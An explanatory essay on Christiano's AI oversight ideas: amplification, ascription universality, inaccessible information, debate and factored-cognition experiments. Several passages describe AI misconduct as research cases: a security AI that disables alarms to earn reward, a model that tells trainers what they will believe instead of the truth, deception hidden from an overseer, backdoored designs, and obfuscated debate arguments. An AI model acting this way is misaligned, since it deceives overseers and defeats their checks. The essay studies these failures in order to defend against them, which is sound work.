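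Christiano would still split the work, because he saw the translator's skill as mostly information about the world that happens to be in her brain. He never expected amplification to supply such information from nothing. Universality depends on whether people who had never learned French could work it out from books, recordings and French speakers.

The decipherment of Egyptian hieroglyphs suggests that deliberate reasoning can do much of this. In the 1820s Jean-François Champollion compared the hieroglyphic and Greek texts on the Rosetta Stone. He counted about 1,400 signs but fewer than 500 Greek words, so the signs couldn't each stand for a whole word. Any one-day worker could have done the counting. But Champollion had also studied Coptic, a late form of Egyptian, since he was a boy, which let him recognise words that someone else would have missed.

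The group may also lose its intuitive sense of what people mean. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* argues that an overseer who learns only in small chunks will interpret language too literally. (A *corrigible* system, in Christiano's sense, is honest, volunteers useful information and follows the user's instructions.) If a user asks for a lunch that uses up everything in the fridge, such an overseer might include the insulin. With enough amplification, the AI could learn what people mean from outside sources. But an overly literal group might misunderstand those sources or ask them the wrong questions, so it would need a fair amount of good sense before it could learn this way.

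Christiano calls the result of this splitting an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. If a speaker has about ten sensible choices for each next word, there are about a billion possible nine-word questions. He asked whether groups of such overseers could still become arbitrarily smart.

Christiano accepted that the groups would lack knowledge that many individuals have, and would fail at some problems those individuals can solve. They would have to get the missing information from the world. A reader asked what many rounds of amplification would add apart from computing power and information, and Christiano said he hadn't meant to suggest they would add anything else. On his view, then, the impoverished overseer must already have every method of reasoning the group will need, or a way to arrive at it by answering simple questions.

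### How simple the questions must be

Splitting tasks this finely protects the members only if every message that could lead a careful overseer to stop cooperating with the user is fairly complex. The group can then break such a message into simpler pieces before anyone reads it.

To make this precise, Christiano imagined someone asking him to come up with a query at random. He might ask about an event in his own life, or sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss coins to choose a branch. Let µ(Q) be the probability that he produces the query Q. Its complexity is

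k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a query he would produce once in 1,024 attempts has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit makes the query half as likely.

Half of the time, he first thinks of some other query and then picks one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. This lets him show when a smaller question is also simpler. Suppose that answering any query raises N smaller questions, and that Q′ comes up in answering the queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on. Then

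µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

If none of the larger queries contributes more than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, Q′ is more probable than each of them, and so has a lower complexity. With N = 16, this condition requires that nobody who sees Q′ can guess the larger query with a probability above 1 in 32, so the group has to remove about five bits of information about it. "When did this happen?" meets the condition, because it could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression, the effects of the Spanish flu or hundreds of other things. A translator who hands the whole sentence to a colleague doesn't meet it, because that removes no information.

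Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition and expected to find a better one. One problem is that k measures how unusual a query is rather than how hard it is. "What is the meaning of life?" might come up once in 100,000 attempts, which gives it a complexity of about 17 bits. There are 81 million ways to ask for the product of two four-digit numbers, so even if one query in a hundred were of this kind, each would have a complexity of about 33 bits. A group could therefore keep breaking its work into queries that are simpler by this measure and end up with questions that nobody can answer.

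The simplest queries, those below some level k⁰, must be rich enough for a group to build any reasoning out of them, but simple enough that none can mislead the person who answers. A higher k⁰ gives the group more queries to work with but also allows more that might be harmful. There may be no k⁰ that meets both requirements.

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that none of 10⁸ queries would mislead a careful overseer, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same with numbers like 10³⁰. He wasn't sure where in between the trouble would start. In bits, that range is about 27 to 100. The impoverished overseer's billion queries, at about 30 bits, are slightly past the point where Christiano felt safe.

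He thought people could test the lower figure directly. Ten people who each try a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, get through about two million a year. If they looked for harmful queries on purpose, he suspected they would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. At 50 times, a year of their work would equal 100 million random queries. At that rate, matching 10³⁰ random queries would take 10²² years, so nobody could establish safety at the higher figure by testing.

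Finding no harmful queries in a random sample would also not prove that there are none. If 100 million random queries contain no harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100 million, at 95 per cent confidence. The ten-level tree described earlier has over a billion members. If each received one query of the same kind, about 33 of those queries would be harmful at that rate.

### A core for reasoning

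If the impoverished overseer is universal, the simple queries and their answers (the giant table described earlier) form what Christiano calls a "core" for reasoning.

A tiny core is enough for computation. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table of rules has 28 entries. Every query is as simple as "What do I do in state 3 if I see a 1?", and none could mislead anyone. This table meets both of Christiano's demands, at least on a loose reading of "any reasoning", but a group that followed it would be the bureaucracy that Yudkowsky objected to. A useful core must also let good judgement in the answers affect what the whole group does.

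William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described what a more useful table might look like. In his example, a team led by an expert called Alice writes down 100 million queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each query, they list the smaller questions to ask and write a short piece of code that combines the answers. The system can then run without anyone present, because it looks up an entry instead of asking a person.

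At five minutes an entry, the table would take about 4,200 person-years, so a large organisation could write it. But Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, had not become generally intelligent by 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work and over 24 million rules and assertions. Its failure doesn't rule out Alice's table, because Cyc stores facts and logical rules, not ways of splitting questions. Still, it shows that a project can collect tens of millions of sensible entries and remain far from general reasoning.

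In another version, Alice's team writes a manual and trains a worker called Bob to follow it. Saunders compared this to learning to translate between English and German, where people can learn to translate any sentence they meet even though nobody could list every ten-word sentence with its translation. Bob can also understand a question with a typo, which a simple table could not handle. Saunders thought either version gave better grounds for trust than a tree of well-meaning but unprepared people, because the team would have studied in advance how the reasoning could go wrong.

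A reader replied that this brings back a problem amplification was supposed to avoid. Part of its appeal was that the system would learn to reason as people do, so researchers wouldn't have to find and solve every important problem of reasoning before building it, but Alice's team would have to find and solve them all first. Saunders partly agreed. The team could add misspelled versions of each question and a thousand questions that check for errors, but it would still need some way to correct every kind of mistake the reasoning could make.

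Christiano expected a good core to contain few final answers to philosophical questions and to be closer to an automated version of the process people use to work them out. If amplification worked well, he gave about a 50 per cent chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand, and 50 per cent to a messy one learned from human examples. People could check an explicit core entry by entry, but with a messy one they would first have to find out what the system had learned.

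## Understanding whatever a simpler computation knows

Suppose a company trains an AI system to keep attackers out of its computers and rewards the system whenever nobody sees a sign of an attack. The system might learn to stop attacks, or it might learn to disable the alarms that would reveal them. An overseer could eventually tell which it had learned, perhaps after years of reading logs. But the company has to decide on the reward today, without the information the system already has about what it did to the alarms.

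Besides being able to solve every relevant task eventually, an overseer therefore has to know whatever the system it judges knows, and know it in time to act. This second meaning of universality compares an overseer with another system, whereas the universality hypothesis is about one agent and a class of tasks. Neither implies the other. A person who could solve anything in a billion years may still fail to notice this afternoon that a program has copied a page from an obscure novel. And a guard who knows everything a burglar alarm registers may be unable to prove Fermat's last theorem, however long he tries.

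This is the "ascription universality" that Christiano tried to define in *Towards formalizing universality*. He chose the awkward name partly to save better names for better definitions.

### What a computation believes

To compare what two systems know, we first need to define what each believes. The overseer, A, answers questions in a fixed language such as English, so Christiano treats its answers as its beliefs. For example, if A answers that there are probably infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, then it counts as believing that. This definition wouldn't work for a system that lied or spoke only Spanish, but it is enough for people who are building an overseer and can try to make it honest.

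The other system, C, may be any computation, and most computations can't answer questions in English. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of *ascribing* beliefs to C, which means inferring them from how it behaves. If C plays chess, one can assume that it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes Black will win a certain line of play. Someone who instead assumes that C is imitating a human player will ascribe beliefs about people to it. If C outputs 1 for 113,327 but would have output 0 if that number had been composite, one can say that C knows 113,327 is prime. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could make this precise, because 113,327 could not have been composite.

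The overseer has to match C's beliefs under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C, including strange ones. An ascription is reasonable if the knowledge comes from C rather than from the person interpreting it. A mathematician could read a proof of Fermat's last theorem into a program that always prints "yes", but the mathematician would be supplying all the knowledge. Christiano had no exact rule for excluding such cases and relied on examples. He called this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

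### Trusting one set of beliefs over another

A better-informed agent won't be closer to the truth on every question. If one program answers "yes" to every open problem in mathematics and another answers "no", one of them is right each time, so no agent could beat both. Christiano therefore asks whose estimates an observer would adopt after hearing about both the agent's and the simpler computation's.

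Let 𝔼[X] be the observer's best estimate of a quantity X, 𝔼¹[X] the overseer's estimate and 𝔼²[X] the computation's. From the observer's viewpoint, 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The property Φ is a fact about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the overseer's estimate is about 0.5 and the computation's is about 0.8", and the vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the observer's estimate of X once she has learned Φ. The right side is what she then expects the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, nothing she learns about both sets of beliefs gives her a reason to depart from the overseer's.

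Suppose a machine part has a 50 per cent chance of a hidden crack. X is 1 if there is a crack and 0 if not, so an estimate of X is the probability of a crack. Two scanners each give the right result 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The computation uses only the first scan, but the overseer uses both. If the first scan indicates a crack and the second doesn't, the computation's estimate is 80 per cent and the overseer's is 50 per cent, because the two scans cancel out. An observer who hears both estimates, and knows which scans each is based on, should say 50 per cent. If she averaged them and said 65 per cent, she would give the first scan too much weight.

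If she hears only the computation's 80 per cent, she has to guess what the second scan found. There is a 68 per cent chance that it also indicated a crack, in which case the overseer says about 94 per cent, and a 32 per cent chance that the overseer says 50. She therefore expects the overseer to say, on average,

0.68 × 94.1 + 0.32 × 50 ≈ 80 per cent,

which is also her own estimate of X. The equation holds in this case too.

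Dominance requires more than accuracy. Suppose the second scanner is replaced with one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and the overseer sees only that scan. The overseer is now more accurate than the computation, but it no longer dominates, because the computation has information that the overseer lacks. If the overseer's estimate is 10 per cent and the computation's is 80, the observer's estimate should be about 31 per cent.

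A "nice" property is one that the observer can confirm from finitely many estimates, each known to limited precision. Limiting the precision avoids a paradox. Suppose X is 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. If the observer learns the exact estimate, she can work out X and see that the estimate is wrong. If she learns only that the estimate is very close to 0.5, she can't tell which side it is on, so she can agree with it without contradiction.

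Christiano wanted the overseer to be better informed in fact, not just in an observer's opinion, but he thought this was unachievable. He argued that the weaker condition is still useful. Suppose C proposes a design for a computer with a secret backdoor. If A dominates C and the backdoor will work, the observer expects A to know about it. When a reader questioned this, Christiano conceded that C will sometimes trick A by luck, because an assumption that A regards as silly turns out to be true. But the observer has no reason to expect this in any particular case.

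Dominance also supports using A's judgements as rewards. If A rewards each action according to how good it expects the result to be, and the system picks the action with the highest reward, an observer who trusts A's estimates will expect that action to be the best available.

### An overseer that grows with the computation

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation. If an overseer can perform 10^15 steps, some computation with 10^20 steps can factor a number that the overseer can't. Christiano therefore gives each computation C its own overseer, A[C], with resources that depend on how complex C is. A family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C.

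In the idealised version, A[C] has no access to C and must rely on its extra resources alone. In the practical version, it can also use C as a hint. For example, if C is the training of a neural network, the overseer might look at the training data and the network's internal numbers.

Christiano told a reader that he hoped for the sort of result in which a version of HCH (the tree of people who consult copies of themselves) with a budget of kn dominates the same version with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1. Oversight would take relatively little compute if k were 2, but it would be nearly worthless if k were a million.

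Christiano compares this to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine with only a modest slowdown. Oversight is harder, because A[C] could run C step by step without understanding what C's numbers mean, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

### Computations that are hard to match

Christiano tested the idea on several computations. In each of the first few, C searches through many programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of old questions, then uses f to answer new ones. Machine learning works roughly this way. Because f has a good record, an observer expects its next answers to be good too, so an overseer can't dismiss f just because its workings are obscure.

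The easiest case is deduction, where f draws conclusions from facts and a few learned axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". The people in HCH can follow the same deductions and check whether the axioms explain the old answers. Suppose an axiom at first seems to have 1 chance in 1,000 of being true, but then correctly settles 20 yes-or-no questions that would otherwise be coin tosses. A useless axiom would do this about once in a million times, so the odds are now about 1,050 to 1 that the axiom is true. HCH can then use the axioms to reach all of f's conclusions, but only if it can see the old questions and answers and the axioms use concepts that people have or can learn.

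**Modelling.** f might simulate a physical scene, down to every atom in a room that contains Alice and Bob in Christiano's extreme example. HCH can check that the simulation predicts well, but the simulation gives only atomic positions, not a plain-English description of what Alice is doing. HCH also needs a "bridging" hypothesis, Christiano's term for one that links patterns of atoms to facts about people. It could search for one that fits what people already know about the scene. Christiano hoped that this search would be little harder than C's original search, because a physical model that explains facts about people must already encode part of the link. That is plausible for facts like where Alice is standing, but less plausible for a private thought that never affected anything in the data.

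**Alien reasoning.** In his third example, f forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a table of numbers. Row i and column i both stand for the same uncertain property of the world, but f has no label showing which property it is. The entry in row i and column j acts as the probability that properties i and j both hold. The entries must follow certain rules. For example, if properties i and j together imply property k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. f finds the table that satisfies these rules and has the largest determinant, a number calculated from the whole table, then takes its forecast from one corner.

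There is a kind of argument for why this should work. Suppose one row stands for something certain and two other properties have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. If nothing else constrains them, the determinant is largest when the probability that both hold is 0.3, which is what one would assume if they were independent. But Christiano didn't think an overseer could rely on such arguments. Finding one might be much harder than finding f, a readable version might be much longer than f, and some methods that work may have no tidy argument behind them.

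HCH would have to learn to trust the table from its record. It would try assigning different meanings to the rows, and prefer an assignment that explains both why the rules hold and why the forecasts are good over a separate explanation for each. Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative". The discussion also assumes that HCH reasons like an ideal statistician who can search enormous numbers of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that a tree of people can do that.

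**Self-improvement.** A program, f, may design a new method, g, that has no track record. People trust new code like this when they understand why it should work. If the overseer dominates f, it knows whatever reasons f had for expecting g to work, and it can use what f knew to understand g. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case. He worried much more about opaque methods that "just work".

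An overseer that satisfied the definition would understand why a rival system succeeds and could copy its methods, so safety need not reduce performance much. It would also notice when a system was hiding something. The definition's main terms are still informal, so for now it is better treated as a description of what a theory of understanding should achieve.

### Whose viewpoint, and which beliefs

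Dominance depends on the observer, which Christiano regarded as a defect. If the observer knows a fact that the overseer doesn't, she has a reason to depart from the overseer's estimate, so a universal overseer has to know everything she knows. Christiano could regard a procedure as universal only if he was its judge or thought that its judge knew everything he did.

A reader gave the example of a random number that the observer has just thought of, and suggested requiring only that, once she has heard the overseer's estimate of X, nothing further about the two sets of beliefs should change her mind. Christiano replied with a counterexample in which the overseer knows which of two envelopes contains £100 and which is empty. The observer has chosen an envelope but hasn't told anyone which. X is the amount in her envelope, so the overseer's estimate is £50. If she then learns what the overseer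 believes about each envelope separately, her estimate changes to exactly £100 or nothing. The overseer still fails the test, only because it doesn't know which envelope she chose.

The problem is worse for the impoverished overseer, who sees only simple questions. A group of such overseers lacks some of an ordinary person's know-how, so it can't be universal from that person's viewpoint. One could judge the group from an equally impoverished viewpoint, but a reader saw no reason to trust that viewpoint. In reply, Christiano said he thought a chemist should be fairly reassured if people who knew little chemistry would expect an AI system to do good. The system might cause a disaster that any chemist could have predicted, but Christiano didn't expect this to be a problem overall. He also said that a good definition of universality shouldn't require this kind of argument, and that he expected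 to replace his own.

Another reader objected to ascribing beliefs to a computation. He had argued elsewhere that one can't deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about how it reasons, and he thought the same was true of beliefs. Christiano replied that he doesn't need to find the one true set of beliefs. Ascribing arbitrary beliefs to an adding machine, even beliefs about what pleases God, makes the machine no harder to dominate, because its computation does nothing to make those beliefs accurate.

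In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger described a way for deception to escape notice. Suppose a system plans to deceive its programmers, and someone replaces it with a table that lists its output for every input. The table's outputs are just as harmful, but the table does no planning, so an overseer who looks only for beliefs inside it finds nothing. Training can likewise store the results of harmful reasoning in a network that no longer does the reasoning. Christiano agreed that the overseer has to dominate the process that produced the table. Researchers would then need to understand the training as well as the finished network.

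Hubinger had also reworded the definition so that a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs contain as much information as any others one could ascribe to it. A reader asked in *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* whether this would include an automatic streetlight. The light is on when it "believes" it is dark, and there is nothing else to learn from it, so it is transparent, but it couldn't oversee anything. Hubinger's wording captures honesty but leaves out the comparison with another system. Christiano still thought Hubinger's approach was probably better in the long run.

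### Information that nobody can check

A year later Christiano was more pessimistic about the private thoughts in the modelling example. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), he considered a model that predicts what Alice will say next, which anyone can check by listening to her. To predict well, the model may represent what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts.

He calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives checkable answers also provides it. For example, the simplest model that predicts the next day might also predict the next year. Everything else is *inaccessible*. What a bank statement shows is accessible, but how much money its owner really has may not be. Similarly, whether an argument is convincing is accessible, but whether it is correct may not be.

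Suppose people train a model to give correct answers where they can check and plausible ones where they can't. They want it to translate its knowledge of Alice into words, but it could learn to give whatever answer the trainer will find most believable, which Christiano calls the "instrumental policy". Once the model understands its trainers well, this policy passes every check that honesty passes, and maybe more, because the truth sometimes looks wrong to people. It may also be simpler to learn, since it only replaces the original question with the question of which answer the trainer will find most believable, whereas honesty requires machinery to turn the model's internal knowledge into English.

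People can't just ignore what they can't check. Christiano imagined a company that made every decision using easily measured tests. It would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and stop doing research, because none of these losses would show up in the tests. He feared that people who rely only on facts they can check would lose out in the same way to AI systems that use everything they know.

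In the terms of Christiano's earlier work on amplification, the gap between accessible and inaccessible knowledge is an obstruction. He no longer thought it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve the whole problem on their own, though amplification remained his favourite starting point. The overseer has neither unlimited time nor the right experiments. A person with both might learn what the model knows, so the gap doesn't prove that people are below a universality threshold.

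In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, restated the problem as a puzzle about an AI system that guards a diamond. If thieves put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may know that the diamond is gone while people watching the screen still think it is there. The puzzle is to train the system to report what it knows about the diamond rather than what a person watching would believe. The Center described several methods and situations in which each would fail.

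In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues instead searched the internal activity of language models for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as consistent beliefs would. On several sets of questions, the pattern tracked the truth fairly well. A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that many other patterns pass the same test. When they added one of two random words to each question, the method often detected which word they had added rather than which answer was true.

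### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, another way to help a limited overseer. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person decides who wins. If one debater claims a large piece of software works, the other can point to one function, then one line in it, and then the version of a library the line uses. The judge only has to check the version. The judge doesn't need to know everything the first debater knows, as long as the second debater knows it and can reduce the disagreement to something simple.

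A debater may know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. A dishonest opponent could argue for a false claim in 1,000 steps, one of which contains a mistake that neither debater can find. A debater who challenges a step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one with the mistake. Researchers call this the "obfuscated arguments problem", and Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that it had come up in experiments with people.

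*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this problem. One debater, the prover, splits the claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator could give every step 99.9 per cent. These probabilities are right for an argument with one mistake in an unknown place. If the prover can't find the mistake either, it can't show that any of them is wrong, so the estimator wins.

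An honest prover with 1,000 correct steps faces a similar difficulty because 99.9 per cent is so close to the truth. The method therefore accepts a correct argument only if it is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the steps' probabilities don't change the conclusion. If every efficient way of splitting up a true claim is unstable, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument wins, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the 2026 revision corrects it.

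Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a stronger guarantee that holds for each question, not just on average. Their example is a claim that is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose the prover names 66 papers as correct and supportive. If the claim is false, at most 49 of them are, so at least 17 are bad, and an opponent who picks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. If the prover names only 50 papers, a single bad one is enough to make the claim false, and the opponent might have to check them all. The new rules let the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

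The debate then moves to the chosen paper, and the prover splits up the claim about that paper. If the opponent has at least a 1 in ρ chance of choosing a false claim at each level, the chance of still having one after d levels is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 repetitions would expose a false claim with 95 per cent probability. If each claim splits into 99 at each of five levels, a complete check would cover about 9.5 billion claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only ask the judge questions and use the answers. Researchers would have to assume something about how human judgements relate to one another to handle more fragile arguments.

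Debate can also reveal some of what a debater knows. Suppose the prover has a *witness*, a piece of information that makes its claim easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that, in a general model of debate with an efficient honest opponent, no rules can guarantee that the witness stays hidden from the opponent and judge together. This matters to a company that wants to protect trade secrets, but it doesn't guarantee that a debate will reveal everything the prover knows.

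The theorems about debate with a limited judge assume that the judge can correctly answer the smallest questions. A person can check the version of a library, and can probably check one paper, given enough help. But if the question is whether Alice is really happy, the debaters may be able to keep dividing it without reaching anything the judge can check, even if both of them know the answer.

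## Experiments in dividing problems

Yudkowsky doubted that people with one day each could invent Hessian-free optimisation, and Christiano replied that the way to settle the matter was by experiment. Ought began running experiments in 2018, with much easier tasks. It gave the name *factored cognition* to solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces of thinking.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes an example in which each person has 15 minutes and can delegate to 100 fast copies. With two levels of copies, the group has 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 members and can do about 2,500 hours of thinking, though Ought's experiments were far smaller.

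### Programming in relay

Between September and November 2018, about 100 programmers took turns at problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A second player, who had not seen this work before, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm. The players started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four.

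The longest chain had 41 players. They had to count the numbers below 10^40 that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program marked each digit that a number had used. At some point a player wrote a line that left the number's first digit unmarked. A program with this mistake rejects 9876543210, the only ten-digit number that qualifies, because it treats the 9 as missing. The line was still there when the 41st player finished, after nearly seven hours of work. One person usually needs 20 to 90 minutes for a problem of this kind.

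To find the mistake, a player had to understand the puzzle, the counting method and a stranger's code within ten minutes. Some players spent their entire turn reading. One of them recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that a newcomer could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

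Other chains lost less. Three players solved a puzzle called Prize Strings by building directly on one another's code. On another puzzle, 13 turns produced an answer off by only 0.00000001, which the website still counts as wrong. Ought noticed that it helped to spend part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person, and to write tests for each part of the program.

The relay's low success rate is weak evidence against dividing problems. Forty-eight hours over 40 problems averages 72 minutes each, so many problems got no more work than one person might have needed. Some players also couldn't have solved these puzzles alone. Most players played only a few rounds, and they usually needed several to stop trying to make as much progress as possible themselves and start preparing the next player's turn.

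Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which seven to ten people from MIRI, the AI company OpenAI and similar organisations answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Software showed each person one question or sub-question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when divided this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part.

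Dividing a computation was much easier. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built a system that stores a person's answers to simple questions and reuses them. After he worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a notation that can express any program, the system could evaluate every other expression without him. Like Minsky's 28-entry table, the system needed very little from a person to become computationally universal, but its universality didn't help anyone answer a reading question.

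### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people can judge an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims that were each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. The judges, who had not read the review, estimated how likely each step was to be valid. At least four judges rated each step, and the group accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

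The final data contained 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims, and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim classified 55 per cent of claims correctly. When they also saw quotations, the figure was 65 per cent, and when the argument was split into steps (about four on average), it was 69 per cent. Always answering "false" would have scored about 51 per cent.

The gain from splitting is therefore four percentage points, and Ought could not tell whether it was real. Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on these rules because judges disagreed so much about individual steps. Under other rules, accuracy for split arguments ranged from 55 to 67 per cent.

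Under the chosen rules, the group accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones. Requiring every step to pass leads the group to reject true claims as well as false ones. For example, if each sound step passes 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a true claim with four steps passes 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

Some of the errors came from splitting up the text. One false claim was that a film is about a group of high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", by which Ebert meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell, because one of them is a college graduate and there are other hints throughout, but no 200-character quotation conveyed this. In other cases, the argument left out something essential, and the second expert couldn't point to a gap by quoting the review. Ought expected larger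 arguments, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, to fix many of these errors, but had not yet tried either.

These experiments don't show what a large, practised group could do. The longest relay had 41 people, compared with the billion in the ten-level tree that cousin_it described. Participants had a few hours of practice at splitting questions, whereas Saunders imagined a team of experts who would study in advance how the reasoning could go wrong. People also did by hand nearly all the work that Ought eventually hoped to automate by reusing answers to common questions.

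One researcher, discussing the work later, didn't expect a few people to solve hard textbook exercises this way without such automation, and thought that Ought had never expected it either. On this account, Ought picked tasks where success would support a case for safe AI, rather than tasks where failure would rule out factored cognition. It would have been impressive if people who had never read a physics textbook had solved its hardest exercise in ten-minute turns. When they fail at something easier, supporters can reasonably blame the size of the group or its lack of practice.

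The successes were also weak evidence, because Prize Strings and the prime-number test have parts that a programmer can see from the start. Participants in these experiments never had to divide up an idea that was too hard for any one of them to understand alone.

### Early trials with language models

Language models solved the problem of finding enough workers. In 2021 EleutherAI, a collective of AI researchers, tried splitting arithmetic problems such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6 for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before. The researchers gave GPT-3 ten examples of how to simplify such expressions one operation at a time, then a new expression to simplify in the same way. On the simplest expressions it got 66 per cent right, against 15 per cent when it answered immediately. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17 and 1.6 per cent.

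To control for the extra computation that written steps allow, EleutherAI put blanks before the immediate answer to match the length of the worked solution. Accuracy fell slightly, so the model was benefiting from the intermediate results and not just the extra length.

In a second task, each function was defined by two calls to a simpler one. GPT-3 listed the calls it needed and combined their results in separate queries, an arrangement closer to a tree of workers. It got 22 per cent right with one level, 5.7 per cent with two and 0.9 per cent with three, because a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. On multiple-choice word problems, it did little better than guessing. Solving those problems requires recognising which formula applies, such as distance equals speed times time, and the worked examples often skipped that step.

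In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) had a person find the steps. A developer starts with a simple division of a task, compares the model's answers with known correct ones, looks for the step that went wrong and splits or rewrites it. One task was to describe the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version found the most relevant section of the paper and extracted the description from it. If that failed, the developer could have the model list the paper's experiments first and then answer the question for each one. Accuracy on new papers rose from 25 to 65 per cent. It rose from 53 to 70 per cent for judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for questions about language-processing papers.

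Reppert and colleagues thought most of the improvement came from helping the model use long documents. The gains are large, but the developer already knew the right answers and could keep changing how the task was divided until it worked, while an overseer facing a new problem would not have those answers.

Combining answers can also be difficult. Reppert and colleagues cite a finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that when a model had answered every sub-question correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

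Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured what workers lose when they can't see the whole question. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 questions to a model closely related to Claude 1.3. One question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The researchers compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of dividing a question. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes sub-questions and answers them in the same text. In *factored decomposition*, it answers each sub-question in a fresh context, without the original question.

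| Method | Correct answers | Change in accuracy when the prompt hints at an answer | Answers that change when someone adds mistakes to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no reasoning | 79.7% | −10.5 points | not applicable |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −11.3 points | 9.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | −16.0 points | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | −3.6 points | 33.6% |

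The two kinds of decomposition differ mainly in what the model's context contains, so using separate contexts lowered the score by about four points. But hints did much less damage, because a model asked only how many members Guster had has no information about which final answer the user favours. This fits Christiano's idea that small questions protect the people who answer them. The last column suggests that the final answer also depended more on the written reasoning, which matters to an overseer who reads that reasoning to find out why the model gave its answer. However, questions about two bands are easy to split, and the model could already answer most of the questions without splitting them.

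### Models that call themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide the work. They store a long text as a variable in a programming environment, so the model doesn't read it directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, and the code can call further models on any part and save their answers. The variable is similar to Christiano's pointers, which let a person pass on a list of a million names without reading it.

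The main tests used GPT-5, released in August 2025, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100. "Depth" is the number of levels of sub-calls the system may use.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare all pairs of entries in a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Classify and count all entries in a list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
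| Answer questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

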